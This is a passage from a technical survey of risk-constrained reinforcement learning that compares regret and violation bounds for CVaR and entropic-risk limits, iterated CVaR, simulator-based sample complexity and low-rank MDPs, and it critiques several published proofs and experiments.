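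The tracking variable is necessary because the limit applies to the episode's total cost. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) instead limits the CVaR of a quantity measured at each step, such as speed. The excess then splits into one term per step, so the agent needs no tracking variable. But the tail then consists of the worst steps, such as the fastest ones, rather than the worst episodes, so this limit does not control the CVaR of the total cost.

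### How much the running cost matters

Randomised policies that depend only on the step and the augmented state are enough under a CVaR limit, at least when the tracking variable takes finitely many values. For any history-dependent policy, we can construct a new policy that, at each step, chooses actions in the augmented state (s, b) with the same frequencies as the old one, averaged over all the histories that led there. By induction, both policies reach each augmented state with the same probability at every step, so they have the same expected return and the same distribution of total cost.

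Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, measured the value of knowing the cost so far in a small ten-step environment. Without a limit, the best policy has an expected return of 25 and an expected cost of 25. They set a cost limit of 15 and searched for the best policy by enumeration, with and without this information.

| α | Best return, state only | Best return, state and cost so far |
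|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| 0.5 | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| 0.1 | 9.40 | 13.93 |

At α = 1, the limit is on expected cost, and knowing past costs doesn't help. At α = 0.1, a policy that ignores past costs loses about a third of the achievable return. The paper's policies take as input how the cost so far ranks among the costs the policy has usually accumulated on reaching the current state, rather than the cost itself.

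### The first bounds for a risk limit

Ghosh and Moharrami proved the first sublinear bounds on regret and violation for an MDP with a limit on risk. Their risk measure is entropic risk, and they apply it to a total utility G, for which higher values are better. The constraint is

−(1/θ) log E[e^(−θG)] ≥ B,

where θ > 0 sets how risk-averse the agent is. The exponential gives low values of G extra weight. For example, if G is 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, its mean is 9. The left side is about 8.4 at θ = 0.1 and 2.3 at θ = 1, and it approaches the worst value, 0, as θ grows.

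Ghosh and Moharrami give an example of why the agent needs memory. The agent first receives either one unit of reward or one unit of utility, each with probability one half. In both cases it then reaches the same state, where it chooses one unit of either. The entropic risk of its total utility must be at least B = 1. A policy that remembers what it received can choose the other, so it always ends with exactly one unit of each and meets the limit. A policy without memory could toss a coin, which gives the same average reward and utility, but its total utility would then be 0, 1 or 2. At θ = 1 the entropic risk of that total is 0.76, which is too low.

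The entropic risk of the utility does not combine with the expected reward into a single sum over steps, so ordinary backward computation fails. Ghosh and Moharrami therefore write it as an optimized certainty equivalent, a maximum over one threshold of an expectation:

max over b of { b + E[u(G − b)] }, with u(t) = (1 − e^(−θt))/θ.

The CVaR of a return has the same form, with u(t) = −(−t)^+/α. For a fixed threshold b, u(G − b) is a single payoff at the end of the episode, and both parts of the Lagrangian are ordinary expectations on the augmented state.

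The algorithm rounds the tracking variable to a grid and repeats four steps:

1. It works backwards through the augmented MDP with optimistic estimates of the return and the final payoff, and picks the action that maximises the return plus λ times the payoff.
2. It chooses the starting threshold with the highest combined value.
3. It raises λ if the estimated entropic risk is below B and lowers λ otherwise, keeping it between 0 and K^(1/4).
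4. It plays the policy for one episode and updates its estimates of the transition probabilities.

The cap in step 3 replaces the bound on the price that strong duality would have provided.

### Where K^(3/4) comes from

Let ξ be the cap on λ, η the step size of its updates and ω the grid spacing. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the factors S, A, H and θ, the proof shows that for every fixed λ between 0 and ξ,

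regret + λ × violation ≤ λ²/η + ηK + ωξK + (1 + λ)√(K/ω).

The first two terms come from the updates of λ, the third from the grid, and the last from estimation errors. Setting λ = 0 bounds the regret by

ηK + ωξK + √(K/ω).

For the violation, the proof sets λ = ξ and divides by ξ. The regret may be negative, and without strong duality the only available lower bound is −HK. The violation is therefore at most of order

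K/ξ + ξ/η + ηK/ξ + ωK + √(K/ω).

To keep K/ξ at most K^(3/4), the cap ξ must be at least K^(1/4). The regret term ωξK then requires a grid spacing ω of at most K^(−1/2), which makes the estimation errors √(K/ω) at least K^(3/4). A higher cap would require a finer grid and increase the estimation errors, while a lower cap would increase K/ξ. Within this proof, K^(3/4) is therefore the lowest power of K that bounds both sums. Any step size from K^(−1/2) to K^(−1/4) gives the same rate.

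The estimation errors depend on the grid because the exploration bonus allows for every possible value function on all pairs of a state and a grid point. This seems unnecessary because the utilities are known, so the agent is uncertain only about the next state. After n visits, the total error in the S transition probabilities is of order √(S/n), and this bound holds for all thresholds at once. With a bonus based on it, the estimation errors would be of order √K, and a finer grid would increase only the computation. Choosing ξ = K^(1/3), η = K^(−1/3) and ω = K^(−2/3) would then give K^(2/3) for both sums. This is derived from the paper's inequalities and is not a published result.

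In full, the published bounds are

regret: Õ( (U + H²S√A) K^(3/4) ),

violation: Õ( U S √(H³A) K^(3/4) ), where U = (e^(θH) − 1)/θ.

The algorithm counts visits separately for each step, but the proof adds up the bonuses as if all steps shared one count. Correcting this multiplies the second part of the regret bound by √H and leaves the power of K unchanged.

The violation is a signed sum, and Ghosh and Moharrami name a bound without cancellation as a direction for future work.

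### The assumption and the exponential factor

Ghosh and Moharrami assume that some policy on the augmented state is optimal. In their setting, this is always true if any policy meets the limit. Utilities are known and deterministic, so the tracking variable takes finitely many values from a given start. The averaging argument above then shows that every history-dependent policy has a counterpart on the augmented state with the same expected reward and the same distribution of total utility. Their regret bound therefore covers the best history-dependent policy.

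The factor U is the largest size of the final payoff, and it grows exponentially with θH. For ten steps, it is 10.5 at θ = 0.01, 17 at θ = 0.1 and about 22,000 at θ = 1. The same factor appears in regret bounds for maximising entropic risk, where it is known to be tight. For CVaR, the payoff has a slope of 1/α and never exceeds H/α in size, which is 200 for ten steps at α = 0.05.

### The grid experiment

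Ghosh and Moharrami tested the algorithm on a 5×5 grid in which an agent tries to move right or down for nine steps and sometimes slips. One cell has a high reward of 1.5, but the cells around it have low utility and unreliable moves. The table shows the average policy over the last 20 of 15,000 episodes.

| Required entropic risk B | θ | Average reward | Entropic risk reached |
|---|---|---|---|
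| 2.2 | 0.0001 | 2.80 | 2.20 |
| 2.2 | 0.01 | 1.95 | 2.76 |
| 2.6 | 0.0001 | 2.24 | 2.57 |
| 2.6 | 0.01 | 1.90 | 2.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.0001 | 1.88 | 2.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.01 | 1.92 | 2.78 |

At θ = 0.0001, the agent gives up reward as the requirement rises, as it should. It falls slightly short of the 2.6 requirement, and neither setting reaches 2.9.

The lower rewards at θ = 0.01 must come from how the algorithm learned. Ghosh and Moharrami attribute them to greater risk aversion, which leads the agent to avoid the risky cell, but this cannot be the main reason because both values of θ impose almost the same limit. No path through the grid has a total utility above 3.2, and for totals between 0 and 3.2 the entropic risk at θ = 0.01 is at most 0.013 below the mean. The policy in the first row would have an entropic risk of at least 2.18 at θ = 0.01, so a slightly safer version of it would meet the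 requirement of 2.2 with a reward close to 2.80. The algorithm instead settled on a policy with a reward of 1.95.

The experiment also used much smaller exploration bonuses than the theorem does, by a factor of more than 4,000 for the reward and more than 280,000 for the utility. With the published rates, the second part of the regret bound falls below HK, the largest possible regret, only after about 10 billion episodes on this grid, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

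### What optimism gives for CVaR

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published theorem that bounds both regret and violation for a limit on the CVaR of an episode's total cost over many steps. Ghosh and Moharrami write that their analysis extends to a CVaR limit but leave the bounds to later work, and Chen's result from August 2026 covers CVaR only as an objective. The derivation below combines known results into such a bound.

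Suppose the agent knows the rewards and costs, which lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and suppose that all costs are multiples of some fixed number. At least one policy meets the limit d. The transition probabilities are unknown and may differ from step to step. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

1. For every grid threshold b between 0 and d, it solves an optimistic linear program on the augmented MDP. The program searches over policies and plausible transition probabilities for the highest expected return with an expected excess of at most α(d − b).
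2. It picks the threshold b_k whose program has the highest value, and plays that program's policy π_k from b_k.

The linear programs are the same as in OptCMDP, the algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, except that the cost is the excess. The real transition probabilities do not depend on the tracking variable b, but a linear program cannot enforce this, because it would have to equate ratios of its unknowns. The program may therefore use different plausible probabilities for the same state and action at different values of b. This freedom only makes the program more optimistic, and all of these probabilities still lie within the same margin of error.

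Regret comes first. Let π* be the best policy that meets the limit, and let b* be its VaR. The VaR is a possible total cost, so b* is on the grid, and it is at most the CVaR and therefore at most d. By the averaging argument, some policy on the augmented state has the same return and cost distribution as π*. With high probability the real environment is among the plausible ones, so the program for b* can choose this policy together with the real transition probabilities. The highest program value is therefore at least V(π*). Writing V̂(π_k) for the program's estimate of the return,

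V(π*) − V(π_k) ≤ V̂(π_k) − V(π_k).

The right side compares the same policy under two sets of transition probabilities. By a simulation lemma, it is at most the expected sum, over the steps of an episode, of H times the total error in the transition probabilities. After n visits that error is of order √(S/n). The agent can pool its visits over all values of the tracking variable. For each step, the sum of 1/√n over K episodes is at most 2√(SAK), so the total over H steps and K episodes is

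Õ(H × √S × H√(SAK)) = Õ(H²S√(AK)).

The bound on the violation starts from the threshold that the agent used. Any threshold gives an upper bound on the CVaR of a cost, so

CVaR_α(C(π_k)) ≤ b_k + E[(C(π_k) − b_k)^+] / α.

Let W_k be the amount by which the real expected excess is above the program's estimate, or zero if it is not. The estimate is at most α(d − b_k), and substituting this gives

CVaR_α(C(π_k)) ≤ b_k + [α(d − b_k) + W_k] / α = d + W_k/α.

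The threshold cancels, as it did in the mirror-image step for CVaR as an objective. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) also uses that step. The simulation lemma bounds the sum of the W_k at the same rate as the regret, so the positive violation is Õ(H²S√(AK)/α).

As with OptCMDP, both inequalities hold in each episode separately, so the bounds apply to positive regret and positive violation. The argument doesn't use strong duality or a policy with a safety margin. If none of the programs has a solution, then with high probability no policy meets the limit.

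If we ignore constants and logarithms, the regret bound for 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps falls below HK after 40,000 episodes. At the same size, the second part of Ghosh and Moharrami's regret bound does so only after 1.6 billion. The violation bound at α = 0.05 takes 16 million episodes because of the factor 1/α. A sharper analysis might reduce this factor to 1/√α. The program keeps the estimated expected excess at or below αd, and Chen used a small mean of this kind to bound the variance of the shortfall.

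### Computation and rounding

The grid increases the computation but doesn't change the rate. If each step costs 0 or 1, an episode of 10 steps has 11 possible totals, so each program in the ten-state example has 44,000 unknowns instead of 4,000. With d = 3, the agent solves four of these programs before every episode. It must choose one threshold and keep to it, because choosing randomly between the solutions for two thresholds can break the limit, as with policies A and B.

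If the costs are not on a grid, the agent can round each one down to a multiple of ω. Rounding down never raises a CVaR, so π* still meets the limit in the rounded problem and the regret bound does not change. The real total cost is at most Hω above the rounded total, so rounding adds at most Hω to the violation in each episode. With ω = 1/√K, this adds at most H√K over K episodes, and a finer grid lowers this bound.

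The derivation assumes known costs. If the agent had to learn the distribution of a random cost, it would also be uncertain about how the tracking variable moves, and the programs would need margins of error for that too.

### Other problems without a bounded price

Slower rates also appear for expected costs when the Lagrange multiplier has no bound. Stradi and colleagues describe earlier methods designed for both costs drawn from a fixed distribution and costs that change arbitrarily. In the fixed case, these methods achieve a rate of √K if some policy has a safety margin, and K^(3/4) if none does.

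Putting information about the limit into the state can avoid this loss. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study an agent that acts in one endless run under a limit on its average cost. Updating a multiplier changes the reward signal, which makes the value functions harder to control. Instead, they keep the accumulated violation in the state, apply a fixed penalty function to it, and subtract any increase in the penalty from the reward. After T steps, regret and signed violation are both of order √T. The best earlier bound for a computationally efficient algorithm, proved for linear models, was of order T^(2/3).

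*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) considers a limit that must hold in the worst environment within some distance of a simulator. Strong duality fails there too. Ganguly and Ghosh add the remaining budget to the state and solve a constrained problem directly, which takes on the order of SAH⁵/ε² simulator samples to find a policy within ε of the best return and the limit. They estimate that earlier methods without an idealised planning routine needed at least 1/ε⁸. Both papers limit an expectation, so they support the general approach but prove nothing about CVaR.

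### CVaR-constrained tree search

One published regret theorem does mention a CVaR limit on cost over many steps. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, add such a limit to Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible continuations, called rollouts, and exploring the promising ones further. Their algorithm, CVaR-MCTS, scores each action by its estimated return minus a multiplier times the amount by which its estimated CVaR exceeds the remaining budget, with bonuses for uncertainty. The theorem states that after T rollouts

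Σ_t (J* − R_t) ≤ c√(T log T),

where J* is the best expected return within the limit and R_t is the return of rollout t.

The sum counts only returns. A search that always took the robot's fast route would score −3.8 per rollout and easily satisfy the bound, even though its CVaR is twice the limit. A separate theorem on safety shows that if a policy's estimated CVaR is within the limit after enough visits, its true CVaR is probably at most ε above the limit. This does not bound how often or by how much the search exceeds the limit. The rollouts are also simulated, so the theorem is about planning time, not losses in a real environment.

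A more serious problem is that when the proof compares the highest-return action at a node to another action, it bounds the difference between their estimated CVaRs by sampling error alone. That is valid only if the two actions have the same true CVaR, in which case the limit would not affect the choice between them. The true CVaRs of the robot's two routes differ by 20, however many rollouts the search runs. At a multiplier of 1 and a budget of 10, the fast route scores 12 − 10 = 2 and the slow route scores 8 + 10 = 18, so the search keeps choosing the slow route. According to the proof, the search should choose the slow route only about log T times, because that route has the lower return.

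The proof also assumes that the multiplier is no larger than the number of limits, although the algorithm does not cap it. Another theorem in the paper states that the multiplier converges to its optimal value. Even if it does, that value may not lead to the best permitted policy because of the duality gap.

Zhang and colleagues report that CVaR-MCTS had higher rewards and lower tail costs than five existing methods in four driving simulations. On the highway task, its reward was 0.76 and its CVaR at α = 0.10 was 0.30, compared with 0.41 and 0.70 for ordinary tree search. A variant that allows for errors in the simulator had a reward of 0.84 and a CVaR of 0.24. These results don't show whether the limit worked. The limit was 0.2 per step, or 4 for an episode of 20 steps. If the reported CVaRs are episode totals, every method was far below the limit, including those that ignore it. If they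 are averages per step, every method exceeded it.

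## What if risk must be limited at every step?

An agent can meet a CVaR limit on its total cost and still enter states where the remaining risk is very high, as long as it rarely does so. In medical treatment or helicopter control, that may be unacceptable. Iterated CVaR addresses this by applying CVaR to the remaining cost at every step. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) proves regret bounds for agents that learn under this criterion.

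### The value still to come

The iterated value of a state is the reward at the current step plus the CVaR of the iterated value at the next state:

V_h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + CVaR_α( V_{h+1}(s′) ) }, with V_{H+1} = 0.

At α = 1 this is the ordinary Bellman equation for expected return. The agent doesn't need a tracking variable, for two reasons. Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the CVaR, so past rewards affect all actions equally. Raising the value of a next state never lowers the CVaR, so the agent can find the best action for each state at the last step and work backwards.

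When outcomes are costs, the agent minimises them, and the CVaR averages the highest values. If the cost of a step is random, the CVaR is taken over both that cost and the next state. In the earlier two-step example, the first step costs 0 or 8 with equal probability. At the second step, the safe action costs 2, while the gamble costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. At α = 0.10, the gamble has a CVaR of 10, so the iterated calculation treats it as a certain cost of 10.

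| Choice at the second step | Static CVaR of the total | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 10 | 10 |
| Always gamble | 14 | 18 |
| Gamble only after a cost of 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Gamble only after a cost of 0 | 10 | 10 |

An agent that minimises iterated CVaR compares 2 with 10 at the second step and plays safe, whatever it has already paid.

### What the number means

Static CVaR is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. Iterated CVaR can't be interpreted this way, because it also depends on when the agent receives information. Suppose a crash costs 10 and happens without warning in 1% of episodes. The static CVaR at α = 0.10 is then 0.01 × 10 / 0.10 = 1. Now suppose a warning light comes on in 10% of episodes, and a crash follows one step later in 10% of those. The agent can do nothing about the warning, and the total cost has the same distribution as before, so the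 static CVaR is still 1. But once the light is on, the CVaR of the remaining cost is 10, and because the light comes on in 10% of episodes, the iterated CVaR at the start is also 10.

Xu, Gao and He (2023) write in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* that applying risk at every step tends to make an agent more conservative. But the iterated CVaR can be lower than the CVaR of the total cost. Suppose the first step leads to state X with probability 0.9 and to state Y with probability 0.1. From X the cost is 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, and from Y it is always 50. At α = 0.10 both states have a CVaR of 50, so the iterated CVaR is 50. The worst 10% of episodes consist of 4.5% that cost 100 and 5.5% that cost 50, so the CVaR of the total cost is 72.5. A policy could therefore meet a limit of 60 on the iterated CVaR and exceed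 the same limit on the CVaR of the total cost.

### How the agent learns

The algorithm of Du and colleagues, ICVaR-RM, works backwards before each episode with the observed transition frequencies and an exploration bonus:

Q̂_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + CVaR_α( V̂_{h+1}(s′) ) + (H/α) √(L / N(s, a)).

Here N(s, a) is the number of past visits to (s, a) and L is a logarithmic term. The algorithm caps each estimate at H and plays the action with the highest estimate. Because the estimates are optimistic, as in CVaR-UCBVI, the regret in an episode is at most the gap between the estimated and true values of the policy played.

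At each step, this gap consists of the bonus, the error from using observed frequencies in the CVaR, and whatever gap remains at the next step. The last part is the difficult one, because CVaR is not linear in the values. The proof uses the inequality

CVaR_α(V̂) − CVaR_α(V) ≤ Σ_{s′} β(s′) ( V̂(s′) − V(s′) ),

where β is the distribution of next states within the worst α share under V. As noted earlier, CVaR is the lowest average that an adversary can produce by making outcomes up to 1/α times as likely. The distribution β produces the lowest average for V, but it may not be the adversary's best choice against V̂, so the average of V̂ under β is at least CVaR_α(V̂).

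Applying the inequality at every step bounds the regret in an episode by a weighted sum of terms of order (H/α)√(SL/N(s, a)). The weight on each term is the probability that the agent would visit (s, a) if the adversary chose the next states. However, the count N(s, a) grows only when the agent actually visits (s, a). If reaching a state takes two transitions of probability 0.1 each, the agent gets there in 1% of episodes, but at α = 0.10 the adversary can send it there in every episode.

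After H − 1 transitions, the adversary's visiting probability can be up to α^(−(H−1)) times the real one. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts this ratio under a square root, and the bonus contributes another 1/α, so the regret bound carries the factor

α^(−(H−1)/2) × 1/α = α^(−(H+1)/2).

For α = 0.1 and H = 10 this is about 316,000. The corresponding factor for static CVaR, α^(−1/2), is about 3.2.

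### When rare states matter

The full bound, for rewards of up to 1 per step, is

Õ( min{ 1/√w, 1/√(α^(H−1)) } × S√(AH³K) / α ),

where w is the smallest positive probability with which any policy visits any state at any given step. The minimum appears because the adversary's visiting probability cannot exceed 1, so it is at most 1/w times the real one. An environment without rare states therefore avoids the exponential factor. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.1, the leading term falls below the largest possible regret after 40 million episodes if w = 0.01. If w is 10^(−9) or less, that takes 4 × 10^14 episodes. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

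Du and colleagues also prove that the exponential factor is unavoidable in some environments. In their construction, the agent moves along a chain of states. From each state it continues with probability α and otherwise almost always escapes to a state with high rewards. The last state in the chain offers A actions, one of which is slightly less likely than the others to end badly. Continuing is exactly the worst α share of outcomes at every step, so the iterated value depends entirely on the choice in the last state. With α = 0.1 and H = 10, the agent reaches the last state about once in 100 million episodes. Static CVaR would give those episodes a weight of at most one ten-millionth.

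Any algorithm has regret of at least order √(AK/α^(H−1)) in such an environment. In a second construction, where w is above α^(H−1), the lower bound is of order H√(AK/(αw)). The upper and lower bounds depend on K and A in the same way, but they differ by a factor of H^(3/2)S/α in the first case and S√(H/α) in the second.

In simulations, ICVaR-RM had much lower regret than an algorithm for expected return and one for entropic risk, which is unsurprising since those two are designed for other objectives. Du and colleagues write that regret rose with α and that this matches their theory, but their bound falls as α rises.

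### The worst path

As α approaches 0, the bounds above grow without limit, and the CVaR of the next state's value approaches the minimum value over all possible next states. In the limit, the agent maximises the lowest return that could occur. This problem, called worst-path learning, is easier in one respect because the agent only has to discover which next states are possible, not their exact probabilities.

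Du and colleagues' algorithm MaxWP estimates each action's value using the worst next state it has seen so far, then plays the action with the highest estimate. It needs no exploration bonus because an unseen next state can only make an estimate too high, so an error makes the agent more likely to try the action it needs to test. The regret bound does not grow with the number of episodes K. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, each state-action pair contributes H/(vp) to the bound, where v is the smallest positive probability with which any policy visits the pair during an episode and p is the probability of the pair's rarest next state. With H = 10, v = 0.1 and p = 0.001, a single pair contributes 100,000. A lower bound contains the same factor of 1/(vp).

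The agent cannot tell an impossible next state from one it has not yet seen, so it does not know when it has finished learning. Du and colleagues leave open how to identify a good final policy under this criterion. The criterion also ignores likelihood, so a disaster with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as one with a probability of one half.

### Learning with a simulator

The exponential factor disappears if the agent can sample the next state from any state and action it chooses, without having to travel there. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, study this setting for an endless run in which each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then plays the role of H. To find a policy within ε of the best, their algorithm needs on the order of

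SA / ( (1 − γ)⁴ α² ε² )

samples, up to logarithms. It draws n samples for every state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities and solves the iterated Bellman equations for them.

A short calculation gives the same rate. Values are at most 1/(1 − γ), so the error in a one-step CVaR estimate is of order 1/(α(1 − γ)√n). If two value functions differ by at most e everywhere, their CVaRs differ by at most e, so errors from later steps add up but do not multiply. With discounting, the total is at most the one-step error divided by 1 − γ. Setting this total to ε gives n of order 1/((1 − γ)⁴α²ε²).

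The exponential factor in online learning comes from the mismatch between the states that matter and the states the agent visits. A simulator removes this mismatch because it supplies the same number of samples for every state-action pair. Discounting only keeps the values finite.

For 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 40 million samples. In the comparable problem with 10 steps and very rare states, Du and colleagues' bound for finding a good policy by exploration is 4 × 10^16 episodes. Deng and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (1 − γα)SA/((1 − γ)⁴αε²), or about 3.6 million samples in the example. This lower bound matches the formula for a fixed α, but the two differ by a factor of up to 1/α when α is small. If α is at least γ, the number of samples needed falls to SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), the same as for expected return.

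For worst-path learning with a simulator, about SA/p samples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, where p is now the smallest positive transition probability in the whole environment. The agent needs to know a lower bound on p to decide how many samples to draw.

A simulator helps more with some risk measures than with others. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) finds that CVaR adds only polynomial factors of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) to the sample complexity, whereas entropic risk adds an exponential factor. Better sampling cannot remove this exponential dependence, because it appears in the lower bounds for entropic risk. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves upper bounds with the same exponential dependence.

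### Milder measures and larger models

Xu and colleagues extend the online analysis to all optimized certainty equivalents, applied at every step. In their proof, the slope of the utility function limits how much more likely the adversary can make a next state. For CVaR the slope is 1/α, so the exponential factor remains. But they use a smaller bonus, because at step h it only has to cover the rewards of the H − h later steps. The adversary's advantage is greatest near the end of an episode, when little reward remains. For α = 0.1 and H = 10, the smaller bonus therefore makes their bound about 150 times smaller than Du and colleagues', once both allow transition probabilities to differ from step to step.

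The Bernstein bonus that sharpened the static bounds does not help in this analysis. The iterated value is not the expectation of a single final quantity, so the one-step variances no longer add up to the variance of such a quantity.

*Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the transitions with F features instead of a table. Its regret bound no longer depends on the number of states, but it still contains α^(−(H+1)/2), and the paper's lower bound contains α^(−(H−1)/2).

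A less extreme risk measure makes learning easier. In *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025) let the agent draw N possible next states at each step and use the expected value of the worst one. This requires a simulator or another way to sample several next states from the same situation, and the agent still has to explore from step to step. With F features, regret is of order F^(3/2) H N^(H−1) √K when N is at least 2.

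More generally, their bound grows with 1 + c + c² + ... + c^(H−1), where c is the largest factor by which the risk measure can multiply the probability of a next state. Over ten steps, the sum is 10 when c = 1, where the measure is expected cost, and 1,023 when c = 2. A measure that puts 90% of its weight on the average of two draws and 10% on the worse draw has c = 1.1 and a sum of about 16, so slight caution at every step raises the bound only modestly.

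### Choosing between the criteria

Du and colleagues recommend static CVaR where bad outcomes only cost money, as in finance, and iterated CVaR where they are catastrophic. They illustrate the difference with two medical treatments at α = 0.05. They assign a loss of 1 to death, 0 to a full cure, and 0.4 to a partial recovery under the first treatment or 0.5 under the second. The first treatment kills 0.25% of patients and the second kills 0.01%. They report static CVaRs of 0.43 for the first and 0.501 for the second, so minimising static CVaR would favour the deadlier treatment.

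The second figure is wrong. Only 1.99% of patients have any cost under the second treatment, so the rest of its worst 5% are full cures and its CVaR is 0.2. The second treatment is therefore better under both criteria. The example works as intended if the usual outcome of the second treatment costs 0.4 instead of 0. The first treatment then has the lower static value (0.43 against 0.441), and the second has the lower iterated value (0.456 against 1). Certain death would also have an iterated value of 1, although the first treatment kills only one patient in 400.

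The best argument for iterated CVaR is consistency over time. Whatever happens, the rest of the agent's plan remains optimal under the same criterion, which is not generally true of static CVaR. But someone who wants to cap the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes needs static CVaR, since an iterated limit neither measures nor bounds that average. Entropic risk doesn't require choosing between iterated and static forms because, as Xu and colleagues note, applying it at every step is equivalent to applying it once to the total.

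All these regret bounds apply when risk is the objective. If iterated CVaR is instead a limit on cost and the agent minimizes mean cost, memory becomes useful again. In the two-step example, the best policy under an iterated limit of 10 is to gamble only after a cost of 0, the same as under the static limit. To follow this policy, the agent has to remember how much of the limit it has used.

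## What is known for large state spaces and neural networks?

The CVaR regret bounds for small MDPs grow with the square root of the number of states, so they are too large to be useful when the agent observes its environment through a camera. A black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible values, and the agent will almost never see the same one twice, so it has to apply what it learned in one state to others. For CVaR as an objective, theorists have proved that this works if the transition probabilities have a simple hidden structure. For a CVaR limit on cost, researchers train neural networks, and no regret bound covers those methods.

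### Transitions with few features

In a low-rank MDP, two lists of F numbers determine each transition probability:

P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ_h(s, a) · ψ_h(s′).

The list φ describes the current state and action, and ψ describes the next state. This structure arises, for example, when every action leads to one of F hidden situations, each with its own distribution of next states. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and F = 5, a full table has 4 million entries per step, while φ and ψ together have 25,000.

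In the linear MDPs described earlier, the agent knows φ. Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, in *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs*, have the agent learn both lists. They assume that it starts with a finite collection of candidate functions that contains the true ones. Their algorithm, ELA, repeats four steps:

1. It plays its current policy up to some step and then takes one or two actions completely at random. Covering every step this way takes H episodes.
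2. It picks the candidates φ̂ and ψ̂ under which the observed transitions are most likely.
3. It computes an exploration bonus proportional to √(φ̂ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̂), where Σ is the sum of φ̂φ̂ᵀ over past data plus a small constant matrix.
4. It subtracts the bonuses from the shortfalls in the learned model, and chooses the policy and starting threshold with the highest optimistic CVaR.

The bonus is large for feature lists unlike those in the data. If every state-action pair had its own feature, Σ would contain the visit counts, and the bonus would shrink like 1/√N(s, a), as in CVaR-UCBVI.

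For rewards of up to 1 per step, the CVaR gaps of the K policies add up to at most

Õ(H³AF²√K / α).

The bound does not contain the number of states, and it depends on the number of candidates only through a logarithm. It also does not contain the exponential factor α^(−(H+1)/2) from the iterated-CVaR bound of Chen and colleagues.

This sum counts the gaps of the policies that ELA computes. It leaves out the losses from the random actions that the agent also takes during its episodes, so it is not the regret of the agent's actual behaviour. The theorem is therefore a PAC guarantee about the final policy. The average gap falls to ε after about H⁶A²F⁴/(α²ε²) rounds. Each round takes H episodes, so the total is about H⁷A²F⁴/(α²ε²) episodes. With 10 steps, 4 actions, 5 features, α = 0.05 and ε = 1, that is 40 trillion episodes, ignoring logarithms.

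A standard argument turns this into a regret bound with a slower rate. The agent runs ELA for the first K^(2/3) episodes, then picks one of the resulting policies at random and uses it for the remaining episodes. Exploration adds at most order K^(2/3) regret. The chosen policy has an expected gap of order K^(−1/3) per episode, which adds another K^(2/3) over the rest.

Step 4 is also hard to compute when there are very many states. A variant called ELLA plans by simulating episodes in the learned model and fitting the shortfalls to the features. Its running time is polynomial and does not depend on S, but it is of order H¹⁹A³F¹²/(η¹⁰α⁶ε⁶), where η is the spacing of the reward grid. In the same example with η = 0.1, that is about 10^47 operations. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the agent can solve the fitting problem in step 2 exactly.

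### Reusing learners for expected return

ELA is an adaptation of Rep-UCB, an algorithm for expected return, just as CVaR-UCBVI is an adaptation of UCB-VI. In their 2025 paper on optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs), Wang and colleagues give one proof for all such adaptations. They run an optimistic learner for expected return on the augmented MDP, where the only payoff comes at the end of the episode. For CVaR, this payoff is minus the final shortfall divided by α. Each episode has three steps:

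1. For every starting threshold b, the learner produces an optimistic estimate V̂(s_1, b) of the best expected payoff.
2. The agent picks the threshold b̂ that maximises b + V̂(s_1, b).
3. The learner supplies a policy, and the agent plays it from b̂.

The learner must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must be at least as high as the true optimal values at every threshold, up to a small error. Second, when payoffs have size at most 1, the gaps between its estimates and the true values of its policies must add up to at most some sublinear R(K). This bound must hold even though the agent picks a new threshold in each episode, after the learner has fixed its estimates.

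The OCE regret is then at most U × R(K) plus the sum of the small errors, where U is the largest size of the payoff. The threshold cancels in the proof, as it did for CVaR-UCBVI. For returns between 0 and 1, U is 1/α for CVaR, or 20 at α = 0.05.

The table shows the resulting CVaR bounds for three learners, without logarithms.

| Learner | Environment | Bound for CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-VI | Small table of states | √(SAHK)/α |
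| Rep-UCB | Low-rank MDP | H³AF²√K/α |
| GOLF | Exogenous block MDP | H√(nZAK)/α |

The Rep-UCB bound is again a PAC guarantee, because Rep-UCB also takes random actions. UCB-VI and Rep-UCB, like CVaR-UCBVI, need to learn only the original transitions.

In an exogenous block MDP, each observation combines one of Z states that the agent can influence with an arbitrarily large part that it cannot. For example, a delivery robot's camera image depends on the robot's position, but also on the lighting and on people walking past. A model of the full observation would be too large to learn, so the GOLF algorithm learns only value functions. It keeps every candidate that roughly satisfies the Bellman equations on past data and acts on the most optimistic one.

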